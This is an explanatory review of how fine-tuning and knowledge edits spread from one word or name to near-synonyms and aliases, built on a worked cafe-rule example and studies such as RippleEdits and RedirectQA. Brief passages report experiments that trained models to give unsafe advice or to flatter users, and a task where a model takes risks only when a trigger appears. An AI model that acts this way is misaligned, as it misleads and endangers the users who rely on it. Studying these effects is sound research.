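| Restaurant | −3 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Library | −3 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the library as the control, relative transfer is (0.70 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.72. The model extended the rule to restaurants although it learned nothing new about them.

This is the simplest form of the association explanation. The calculation doesn't include the rule itself, so a lesson about table service would carry over to the near-synonym as much as one about hygiene ratings.

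Relative transfer can rise with longer training even if the words are no more alike. In the example, it would be 0.46 if training stopped at 3 times the cafe vector and 0.99 at 12 times. The restaurant's score always rises 0.64 times as much as the cafe's, but the probability for "cafe" can't go above 1, so the probability for "restaurant" catches up. Comparing the changes in scores, as well as in probabilities, would help experimenters avoid mistaking the effect of longer training for greater similarity between the words.

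If training could also change the bias, every score would rise, including the library's. Subtracting the control removes this shift completely if the comparison uses scores, but only approximately if it uses probabilities.

### Adding a counterexample

Now suppose that restaurants are exempt, and the company adds this to the training data. The model has to give "cafe" a probability of 0.95 and "restaurant" a probability of 0.05. Many sets of three weights would do this. But training from zero only ever adds multiples of the cafe and restaurant vectors, and the one solution it can reach this way is also the smallest set of weights that fits:

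w = 10.16 × cafe − 6.50 × restaurant = (2.93, 6.10, −3.90)

Compared with the earlier weights, these make the output depend less on the first number, which cafes and restaurants share, and more on the second, which only cafes have.

The correction affects other words too. Let bistro = (0.9, 0.3, 0.316), which has a cosine of about 0.90 with "cafe" and 0.91 with "restaurant". The counterexample lowers the probability that the model applies the rule to bistros from 0.92 to 0.56, although no training example mentions bistros. The probability for libraries, which have something in common with restaurants, falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

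The fall for bistros is an improvement only if Ashby's rule exempts them. If the town counts bistros as cafes, the company has fixed one error and introduced another, and it would need to add bistros to the training data too. The counterexample makes the spread more selective by moving a boundary between similar vectors, but it contains no information about why restaurants are exempt.

### What the example leaves out

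The three representations in the example stay fixed. Fine-tuning a real model usually changes the representations as well as the weights applied to them, so the representations of two words can become more or less alike during training. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) describe the gradient dot products as a measure of similarity that changes as the network trains. These products stay almost constant only in very wide, suitably initialized networks trained with very small learning rates.

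When the similarities stay constant, the formula holds for the whole of training, and the change in the answer about a restaurant is a weighted sum of the restaurant question's similarities to the training questions. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that penalizing movement away from the original weights brings fine-tuning closer to this simple case. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always behave this way, and that too strong a penalty can prevent the model from learning the task well.

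Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, measured the step size at which the approximation fails in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each of 100 facts, they changed the weights of one layer to make the right answer to a question more likely, then compared the predicted rise in the answer's score with the actual rise. The prediction was almost perfect up to a step size of 0.001. At 0.01 it was slightly too high, and at 0.1 it explained only 19% of the variation between facts. However, they tested each update on the fact it was meant to change, and the prediction might fail at a smaller step size for a related fact.

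A real model also has many layers, and its representation of "cafe" depends on the rest of the question. For a single layer and token, the contribution to the dot product is

(a · a′)(δ · δ′)

where a is the list of numbers that enters the layer, δ shows how strongly each number leaving it affects the final score, and the marked versions belong to the restaurant question. Longer texts need a sum over pairs of tokens. A high contribution requires two things: "cafe" and "restaurant" must be similar when they enter the layer, and the answer must depend on the layer's output in a similar way. Both can differ between a question about hygiene and one about table service. A real model could therefore spread one rule more than the other, even when it trains on a single word, so the formula is compatible with the concept explanation.

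The dot product is the same in either order. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points out that, under this approximation, training on either of two examples therefore affects the other equally. This might seem to imply that the cafe rule should transfer to restaurants exactly as well as a restaurant rule transfers to cafes.

Relative transfer also depends on how quickly the model learns each taught word. Suppose the restaurant vector in the example were twice as long. Raising the cafe's score by 6 would then raise the restaurant's by 7.68, but raising the restaurant's score by 6 would raise the cafe's by only 1.92. This difference would come entirely from the length of one vector, but it would look as if the model had learned something about the direction of the relationship.

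### Gradient similarity and what spreads

If the formula predicts changes well, the model's answers to questions with similar gradients should change together, and researchers could estimate how a lesson will affect answers about restaurants before teaching it. They would have to measure the gradients directly, since similar representations don't guarantee similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts in Llama 2 7B and found that the similarity of their representations was a poor predictor of the similarity of their gradients.

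The best-known test comes from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* They used two weight-editing methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, both old models by now. In their main example, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian, and the model should then conclude that DiCaprio's language is Arabic. For each pair of facts, they calculated

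gradient similarity = cos(∇P(a | q), ∇P(a′ | q′))

where q and a are the edited question and its original answer, and q′ and a′ are the related ones. One of their measures of spread was the rise in the log-probability of the right related answer divided by the rise for the edited fact. This is close to relative transfer, but without a control.

An edit spread more when the gradients were more similar, with correlations as high as 0.85. Some questions referred to the subject by another name, which is the closest the study comes to testing near-synonyms.

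High similarity doesn't mean that an edit will spread correctly, however. After the edit, the models also answered "Syria" when asked which country DiCaprio was not a citizen of. The paper's abstract links its failures to low gradient similarity, but here the similarity was very high. This fits the formula, because an update that makes "Syria" more likely after one sentence will also make it more likely after another sentence that uses the same weights. The models made a related error with languages, sometimes answering "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and there too the wrong answer had the higher similarity to the edited fact.

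In another failure, edits made to the bilingual model Baichuan in one language often didn't carry over to the other. The gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity close to zero, so in this case low similarity did go with edits not spreading.

If shared gradients cause changes to spread, gradient similarity should predict unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between similarity and change in tasks where the related facts should have stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the measure is specific to wanted effects, but it counts against gradient similarity as a general explanation. The study is also only correlational, and the editing methods don't simply take the gradient steps that the formula describes.

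Chang and colleagues also found the problem with negation in newer models. They compared pairs such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", each followed by "Paris". An update that raises the probability of "Paris" in one should ideally lower it in the other, which requires a cosine of −1. The average was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. These figures may be unusually high because the researchers used only the last layers of each model, and both sentences in each pair ended with the same word. Training on a sentence such as "Restaurants do not have to post their ratings" could therefore be a risky way to teach an exception to the cafe rule, because it might partly strengthen the link between restaurants and posting ratings.

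The similarity between two questions' gradients can depend more on the format of the answer than on the subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks so that models had to answer in seven formats, including "yes" or "no", a choice of letters, and a structured data format. Across eight models, gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark with different answer formats had a similarity of about zero.

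Two questions about posting ratings would therefore look similar in this test partly because both call for a "yes" or "no". To measure how much of the similarity comes from the category words, a researcher would need to compare the cafe question with the same question about a garage. The result also suggests that a rule taught through yes-or-no questions might have less effect when a user asks the model to write a restaurant's opening checklist.

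### Why a smaller update may not help

In the worked example, a company can't keep restaurants out of the lesson by changing the weights as little as possible. Smaller changes would lower the probability for restaurants, but they would also weaken the lesson about cafes.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general version of this result. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs for some other set of questions. For fine-tuning on a few examples that stays close to the linear case, they show that

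spillover ≥ c (γ r / σ)²

c is a constant, r is the size of the model's errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, and σ is the largest effect that one unit of weight movement can have on those examples. Correcting the errors requires moving the weights by at least about r/σ. The overlap γ is the smallest typical effect that one unit of this movement can have on the other questions, so some spillover is unavoidable if γ is greater than zero.

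In the worked example, the cafe's score has to rise by 6, so r is 6. Since σ is 1, the weights must move 6 units along the cafe vector. The library's overlap with the cafe is zero, so its score doesn't change. The restaurant's overlap is 0.64, so its score rises by 0.64 × 6 = 3.84. Adding a counterexample avoids this rise because it makes the weights move in a different direction.

The proof assumes that training minimizes squared errors, which isn't the usual loss for language models. The guarantee also weakens as the number of training examples grows, because it depends on the direction with the least effect elsewhere. Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on linear models and very small neural networks. A penalty on weight movement made the weights move less, but didn't prevent large spillover when the overlap was high.

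They also report that spillover can grow as the other inputs move farther from the training data. This happens because they produced the more distant inputs by increasing the spread around the same average, which made the inputs larger, and a weight change in a linear model has a bigger effect on larger inputs. The experiment shows that ordinary distance can be a misleading guide to spillover, but it gives no reason to expect a cafe rule to affect libraries more than restaurants.

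Evidence from real language models comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe medical or sports advice. They then counted unsafe answers on the training topic and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They converted each rate with Φ⁻¹, a function that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and found an approximately straight line for each pair of topics:

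Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

For a given pair of topics, different models mostly fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, mainly moved a model along that line. A model that gave fewer unsafe answers about home repairs had usually also learned the medical behavior less well. The worked example has a similar line, with the restaurant's score rising by 0.64 for every point the cafe's rises.

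Restricting training to certain layers had a larger effect. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers, but 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training only the last three layers also gave lower slopes than training the whole model for all ten pairs of topics in the main comparison model, Qwen2.5-14B. Frozen weights contribute nothing to the dot product in the gradient formula, which may explain how this happens.

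The method might not work for every kind of lesson. When the researchers taught models to flatter users, the flattery spread almost completely to other topics, whichever layers they trained. Unsafe advice is also a broad behavior, whereas the cafe rule is a single fact, so it is unclear whether training only the later layers would limit a lesson to one word.

### Valid and false conclusions from the same process

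Training can create new links between words, so a fixed measure of similarity can't explain every case in which an update for one word changes another. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with invented people. Suppose a model is trained on the facts that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris. It can sensibly infer that Raul speaks French. But if it is trained on "Alice codes in Java" instead of "Alice speaks French", it may also infer that Raul codes in Java.

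The researchers fine-tuned five models on data with five such pairings at a time. The data included the first fact, such as where someone lives, for every person, but the second fact for only 20% of them. The models had to supply it for the rest. The table shows the average number of wrong answers a model ranked above the expected one, so 0 is a perfect score. For the shuffled column, the researchers matched each city with the wrong language.

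| Model | City and language | City and language, shuffled | Country and coding language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

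Huang and colleagues conclude that the same ability produces both valid generalization and hallucination, but the evidence for the false links is uneven. With ten possible answers, random ranking would give an average rank of 4.5, counting from zero, and a model that knew only which five were of the right kind would average 2. Against these baselines, Qwen 2 didn't learn the shuffled languages at all, and Gemma 2 and OLMo barely learned the link between professions and colors. Other arbitrary links were nearly as strong as the real one.

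"Hallucination" may also be too harsh a word. If every Parisian in the data whose coding language is known uses Java, then Java is a reasonable guess for Raul, and a person with no other information might make it too. The error is applying the pattern outside the data, where living in Paris is weak evidence of which coding language someone uses.

To find out how the link forms, the researchers trained a very small transformer with one attention layer. A simplified version of its task fits in a table with one missing entry:

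| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | ? |

A network that stores the table as one matrix tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is smallest when the missing entry is 0, so the network makes no inference about Raul. Attention layers normally store the table as the product of two matrices. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training then favors a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Roughly, this norm is low when a few shared patterns can account for the whole table. It is 2.24 if the missing entry is 0, but only 2 if the entry is 1, because Alice and Raul then have the same column.

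In the experiment, both versions learned the training facts perfectly, but only the one with two matrices supplied the missing facts correctly. The names had no similarity to one another at the start, so the network must have linked them through shared facts. It had no mechanism for checking whether the connection between those facts made sense.

The same could happen with places. If a company trains a model on examples of cafes and diners that serve food and must post ratings, the model may extend the rule to restaurants, which also serve food. If all the cafes and diners in the data happen to have striped awnings, the model could instead apply the rule to places with striped awnings. Examples of places with striped awnings but no rating, such as a bookshop, would help prevent this.

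### How far the effects reach

In some experiments, fine-tuning has less effect on questions that are less related to the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views shifted less on questions that were more distant in meaning, though the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on invented documents about factory farming, gig work and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in later tasks.

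The researchers conclude that stated preferences spread to behavior more readily than facts from documents do. The two experiments also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on distant topics in ways that are hard to connect with what it was taught. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on just under 100 examples each, one to name favorite teams from coastal US states and the other to name teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, and asked both to rate their support for nine political positions or institutions on a scale from 0 to 9.

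Both versions changed in much the same way, and neither clearly moved left or right. For example, the original model almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both new versions sometimes gave it a 1. When Terry asked the southern version to explain a rating of 1, one reply was that it should have been a 9. Some of the coastal version's explanations made no sense.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original usually denied having, or that training may have made them less coherent. A third version trained on favorite colors would have helped show whether sports mattered. Without one, the comparison between regions is the best control available, and it provides little evidence that the link between teams and politics spread. An experimenter who tested only the southern version could easily have concluded that the link had spread.

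Training can also spread to distant topics in a more orderly way. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in that century, even on questions unrelated to birds. The names shared a period as well as a subject, and the period seems to have had the wider effect. Association could explain this, because such names mostly appear in old texts. The model may also have formed something like a representation of the period and used it in its answers.

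Either way, training can spread features of the examples that their writer never meant to teach. If the examples about Ashby's cafes all sound like official notices, the model might become stricter about rules in general. It would then be more likely to tell restaurants to post their ratings, but also more likely to tell garages to do so.

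## Whether a fact learned under one name is found under another

It is often debatable how far a rule about cafes should extend to restaurants, but a fact about a person or thing holds whichever name is used. Jack Back is a pseudonym of David Guetta, so if Guetta is a DJ, Jack Back is too. A model that answers correctly under one name and wrongly under the other must therefore depend at least partly on the name itself.

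### Thousands of facts under other names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on such cases. Their dataset, RedirectQA, starts from 14,672 facts, such as a person's occupation or birthplace, in the public database Wikidata. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. This gave them 15,888 pairs of questions, each pair asking for the same fact once under the article's title (the main name) and once under an alternative name.

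Spelling variants changed the models' answers least often. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Aliases and abbreviations changed answers much more often. The same model called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, an alias of his, an actor. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain the familiar one. Common misspellings and other errors generally fell between spelling variants and aliases. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, though not always, and none of the 13 models tested was fully consistent. They included GPT-4o-mini but none of today's leading models, which may well do better.

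A pilot study with Pythia-12B, on a related dataset called PopQA, gives exact counts for 14,489 pairs:

| | Right under the main name | Wrong under the main name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. That figure understates its inconsistency, because it failed under both names in nearly half of the pairs. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the main name, it got 40% wrong under the alternative.

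The 608 reverse cases are odder. In a similar case from RedirectQA, Pythia-12B answered incorrectly that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly that Pepillo II, the same man, plays soccer. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't always recall a fact best under the name Wikipedia's editors prefer. Some of these successes may be luck, though, since soccer is a fair guess for anyone called Pepillo II. Asking about an invented player with a similar nickname would have helped to check this.

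The researchers also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belong to the same thing. It answered yes for only a third of the true pairs, and its balanced accuracy was 52%, where guessing would give 50%. It did about equally well on initialisms and long names, although facts carried over much better to long names. As with Mehri and Schütze's inert facts, a model's answers about how two words relate seem to be a poor predictor of how it will use them.

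### One stored fact or several

If a model kept a separate copy of each fact for every name, its accuracy with the name "Pelé" should depend on how often the training text contained "Pelé", not on how often it contained "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". Nishida and colleagues checked this for three families of models with public training data, using a program that finds names in text and identifies whom or what each one refers to.

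In Pythia-12B, total mentions of a person or thing predicted accuracy even after controlling for the frequency of the particular name, with a partial correlation of 0.15 for both main and alternative names. With total mentions held constant, the name's own frequency had a partial correlation of 0.06 for alternative names and about zero for main names. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help with questions that use another, which suggests that the model's stored knowledge is partly shared across names.

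This is fairly weak evidence. The correlations are small, and the Pythia analysis could use only 4,284 of the dataset's 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the program had to find both the subject and the name in the training text. If the program miscounts individual names, total mentions may also be a proxy for a name's true frequency. The relative strength of the two predictors also varied between models. In OLMo 2 32B, the largest model in this analysis, an alternative name's own frequency was a better predictor than total mentions (0.11 against 0.07).

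A more basic limitation of RedirectQA for the question about cafes is that pretraining text uses several names for most well-known people, so nobody knows which name the model learned a given fact under. Knowledge editing lets the researcher choose that name.

### What an edit changes

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe the usual procedure with the example of making a model answer that Apple, not Google, developed the Chrome browser. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In its last step, the block multiplies a list of numbers k, called the key, by a matrix of weights W to produce another list v, called the value. Many editing methods treat W as a memory in which the key identifies the subject and the value carries a fact about it. The edit has four steps:

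1. Run the model on "Chrome" after various openings, and average the keys at the last token of the name.
2. Search for a change to the representation at that token that makes "Apple" a likely continuation of "Chrome was developed by". This determines a new value, v*.
3. Compute a change Δ to the weights for which (W + Δ)k = v*.
4. Add Δ to W.

The smallest change that satisfies the equation in step 3 is

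Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

If another name for Chrome has the key k′, the edit changes its value by

Δk′ = [(k · k′) / (k · k)] (v* − v)

So the edit affects the other name in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. Similarly, a training step on one example affects another when their gradients overlap. If the fraction in brackets is 0.8, the other name gets 80% of the change, which may be enough to make "Apple" the most likely answer. The calculation does not take into account whether the two names refer to the same thing.

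Real methods are more complicated than this. ROME edits a single layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit keeps the change out of directions used for unrelated facts. SUIT, the method of Park and colleagues, also removes features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun, from the key.

### Prince and Prince Roger Nelson

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test of whether an edit reaches other names. It is part of a benchmark, RippleEdits, that covers several kinds of fact an edit should or shouldn't change. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In the subject-aliasing test, the model is then asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, an alias listed in Wikidata. Scores were at least 86.8% across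 three editing methods, a method that states the new fact in the prompt, and five models that are now old.

Two filters inflate that figure. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked under the taught name, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. An alias that never led the model to the old fact would therefore be excluded, and "Jack Back" may be one. "Prince Roger Nelson" also contains the taught name, so a model that tied the new fact to the string "Prince" might pass.

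Few other tests exist. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier editing benchmarks, of which only RippleEdits tests other names for the subject. The recent papers *SUIT*, *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) use RippleEdits to compare methods. The table also includes LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

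| Source | Model | Method | Right under other names | Right on logical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Not stated | MEMIT | 13% | 19% |
| | | AlphaEdit | 100% | 21% |
| | | SUIT | 100% | 26% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 76% | 19% |
| | | LoRA | 99% | 24% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | MEMIT | 60% | 22% |
| | | LoRA | 99% | 18% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 22% | – |
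| | | ROME | 53% | – |
| | Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 79% | – |
| | | ROME | 73% | – |

The most striking contrast, 13% for MEMIT against 100% for AlphaEdit, comes from just 100 edits to facts about popular subjects. MEMIT's low score probably reflects general damage to the model more than a specific problem with aliases. MEMIT also scored only 7% on a test of whether old answers survive, such as whether Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister, while the other two methods scored 100%. MEMIT's much higher scores on Llama models in the other two papers also support this explanation.

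LoRA's 99% on the alias may be partly due to the edited model giving the new answer too readily. After these edits, the Llama model correctly answered only 46% of questions about other facts concerning the same subject, and the Qwen model only 29%. RippleEdits has no matching question about an unrelated person, so its scores can't be converted into relative transfer.

SUIT's perfect score is more informative because, on Llama 3, only about 0.4% of its effect on the edited prompts came through the parts of the key that many subjects share, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit. If SUIT's edits still carry over to the aliases, the two names presumably share something more specific to that person or thing. This could be the model's representation of the individual or a shared word such as "Prince".

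Differences in scoring make finer comparisons risky. Cao and colleagues report that with one variant of their method, only 5% of edits worked but the alias score was 100%, so the two figures can hardly cover the same edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids strong conclusions from most of its RippleEdits scores because each condition leaves a different set of edits to test.

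The results for facts stated in the prompt disagree even more. Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3 to imagine the new fact and found a perfect alias score on all three parts of the benchmark. Cao and colleagues stated the fact after 16 worked examples and got 1% with GPT-2 XL and 5% with Llama 2 7B, although both models usually gave the new answer under the taught name. The two studies used different models and prompts, and possibly different scoring, so it is hard to tell what caused the gap. Models usually handle synonyms in a prompt well, so the worked examples seem a more likely cause of the low scores than the change of name.

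### Why consequences lag behind names

RippleEdits tests whether an edited model gets the logical consequences of a new fact right. For example, if Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling. Edited models mostly get these consequences wrong. After MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL on popular subjects, Cohen and colleagues measured 100% accuracy on aliases (other names for the subject) but 6.7% on logical consequences.

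The editing formula helps explain the gap. A question about an alias requires the same new value and probably has a similar key. The question about Carminowe's sibling has a different key, and its answer is "Prince", which the edit never made more likely. Other consequences involve the edited subject but have a different answer, so moving the subject's value towards the new fact doesn't help much.

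Dong and colleagues point out that some failures may not be due to the edit, because a test question may also depend on a second fact that the model has wrong or lacks. They also worked out the consequences of edits in advance and inserted them as further edits. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on logical consequences from 19% to 59% but lowered accuracy on questions using other names from 76% to 66%. The model was taught the consequences directly, as with Lampinen and colleagues' expanded training data, so the higher score doesn't mean that the original edit spread any further.

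This pattern fits the association explanation quite well. A new fact carries over to names that the model already encodes similarly, but the model doesn't reliably infer what else must be true. If the model applied the cafe rule to an alias, that would not be evidence that it had used the reason cafes must post their ratings.

### When the edit concerns a category

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, moved kinds of things into new categories, whereas most edits change facts about a named person, place or product. For example, they edited Llama 2 7B to treat a cobra as a dog, then asked it whether a cobra barks. The table gives results for 976 such edits, counting only properties that should have changed.

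| | New category right | New properties right |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% |
| Stating the change in the prompt | 100% | 47% |
| People | – | 86% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the properties, so fine-tuning taught the model to say "dog" without making it treat the cobra as one. With ROME, the model also applied some of the category's properties, although the edit never mentioned them. That wouldn't happen if the edit had affected only the taught sentence. Association could explain it, though, because an edit that makes "cobra" more like "dog" inside the model should also make "barks" more likely.

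Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, replaced the definition of a category word such as "publisher" with that of another category, then asked the model whether the word's old members, such as Victoria University Press, still belonged. On Llama 2 7B, the best methods changed the answer in only about a third of cases. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced the new definition perfectly but changed fewer than 1% of its answers about members. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also reports that models edited with ROME still assigned the old members to the redefined category.

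So a change to a category reached its members only some of the time. Neither *TAXI* nor the study of definitions checked whether such a change also reached synonyms. A new definition would be an awkward way to test this, because if somebody redefines "publisher", it isn't clear that "publishing house" should change too.

The closest test of common nouns is older and used small models. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models to judge everyday statements as true or false, then edited them to correct their mistakes. After an edit for "Sunglasses block sun", the model should also accept "Shades block sun". After one for "Soil absorbs oil", it should accept "Dirt absorbs oil" but not change its judgment of "Rocks absorb oil", which makes rocks a control much like the garage in the cafe example.

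Their version of MEMIT did well both on statements that should change and on those that shouldn't, while fine-tuning tended to do well on one at the expense of the other. This is encouraging for near-synonyms, but the score for statements that should change also includes replacements for the verb and the object, such as "Soil consumes oil". The score also counts correct answers after the edit, so a model that judged "Dirt absorbs oil" correctly before the edit would get credit for transfer that never happened.

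The same study found that editing at the subject, as the Chrome procedure does, isn't always best for common-sense knowledge. Allowing edits at the verb or the object, with a better choice of layers, raised accuracy (F1 score) by 2.0 to 4.6 points on GPT-2 XL. The choice of word could matter for Ashby's rule, because an edit at "cafes" should spread to words with similar keys, while an edit at "post" might reach any business that posts something, including garages.

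### From proper names to common nouns

Tests on proper names probably overstate, in one respect, how hard transfer is between "cafe" and "restaurant". Many aliases are rare, and a model may have learned little about who Jack Back is, whereas "cafe" and "restaurant" are both common words.

In another respect, tests on alternative names make transfer between near-synonyms look easier, because some of the names overlap. "Prince Roger Nelson" repeats the taught name and "J M Coetzee" differs from the original only in punctuation, but "cafe" and "restaurant" have no such overlap. Pseudonyms and initialisms are a better comparison, and they are among the names for which RedirectQA found the least consistency.

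The larger difference is that an alias test counts all transfer as correct. To detect a model that transfers too much, the test would need facts that are true of the name but not of its bearer. For example, a record may have "Jack Back" printed on it but not "David Guetta". RedirectQA and RippleEdits don't test for this, so a model that treated aliases as interchangeable in every sentence could get full marks on both.

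## What training changes inside the model: a concept or a word

A model's answers may not show what it learned from a rule about cafes. If it says a restaurant should also post its rating, training may have changed how it treats places that serve food, or may only have made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To find out, researchers compare the model's activations before and after training, then alter the activations to see which differences affect its answers.

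### Meaning and spelling before the lesson

Before any fine-tuning, a language model encodes both what a word means and how it is written. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated the two by studying attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They looked for heads that help a model repeat text from earlier in the prompt. Some, which they call token heads, copy the next token even in a string of nonsense. Others, which they call concept heads, attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word.

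The researchers then disabled each group by replacing its output with an average. Without its main concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were disabled instead, the model could still handle synonyms, but it could no longer copy nonsense and paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat exactly. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but disabling token heads in Pythia 6.9B gave less clear results.

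In another test, the researchers took the output of the concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and copied it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then tended to answer the second prompt with the Chinese for the first word, so the heads had carried over that word's meaning but not the language.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the weights of these heads to filter Llama 2's representations. With the concept filter, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right word (Beijing) 80% of the time, compared with 47% without a filter. The token filter was better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Without a filter, the cosine similarity between "cafe" and "restaurant" mixes concept and token information, so it can hide part of what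 the words have in common.

Work on Anthropic's Claude models also points to shared meanings. The researchers break activations down into features, directions that each tend to be active for one recognizable thing. When they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also changed the features directly. According to a review by ht0324 of their 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they could separately replace the request for an antonym with one for a synonym, "small" with "hot", or one language with another. The review notes that such swaps could need about four times the usual activation, so the features may not be the whole mechanism.

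The same paper, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, includes a case in which the concept's name never appears. The model read a description of a pregnant patient's symptoms and had to suggest one more to ask about. The description activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Those features affected the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis.

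Context may also strengthen shared representations. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared paragraphs in English with the same paragraphs in French. The last sentences had more active features in common than the first ones. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had fewer in common than the first, so the increase probably reflects meaning. A model might therefore treat "cafe" and "restaurant" more alike, or more selectively, after a page about Ashby's regulations than in a one-line question.

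Translations usually share more of their meaning than "cafe" and "restaurant" do. These results also concern what a model can represent before it is taught the rule, and fine-tuning might or might not use those representations.

### A lesson that acts as one constant vector

The best evidence that fine-tuning can use existing concepts comes from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on its training data to answer a different kind of question. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four such tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B:

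| Task | What the training examples show | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model always picks the risky option, or always the safe one, with no labels | Whether the model is risky or cautious |
| Trigger | The model takes risks only when the prompt contains a trigger | Whether it has such a trigger |
| Location | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | Which city it is, and facts about it |
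| Function | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | What the function does |

The researchers used LoRA on a single layer, where it adds a vector to the layer's output. This vector could in principle differ for every token. They recorded it at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They plotted the results for three tasks, leaving out the trigger task. In those three, the cosine between any two vectors was nearly always close to 1 or −1. The training had therefore added almost the same direction whatever the text was about, though its strength, and perhaps its sign, could vary.

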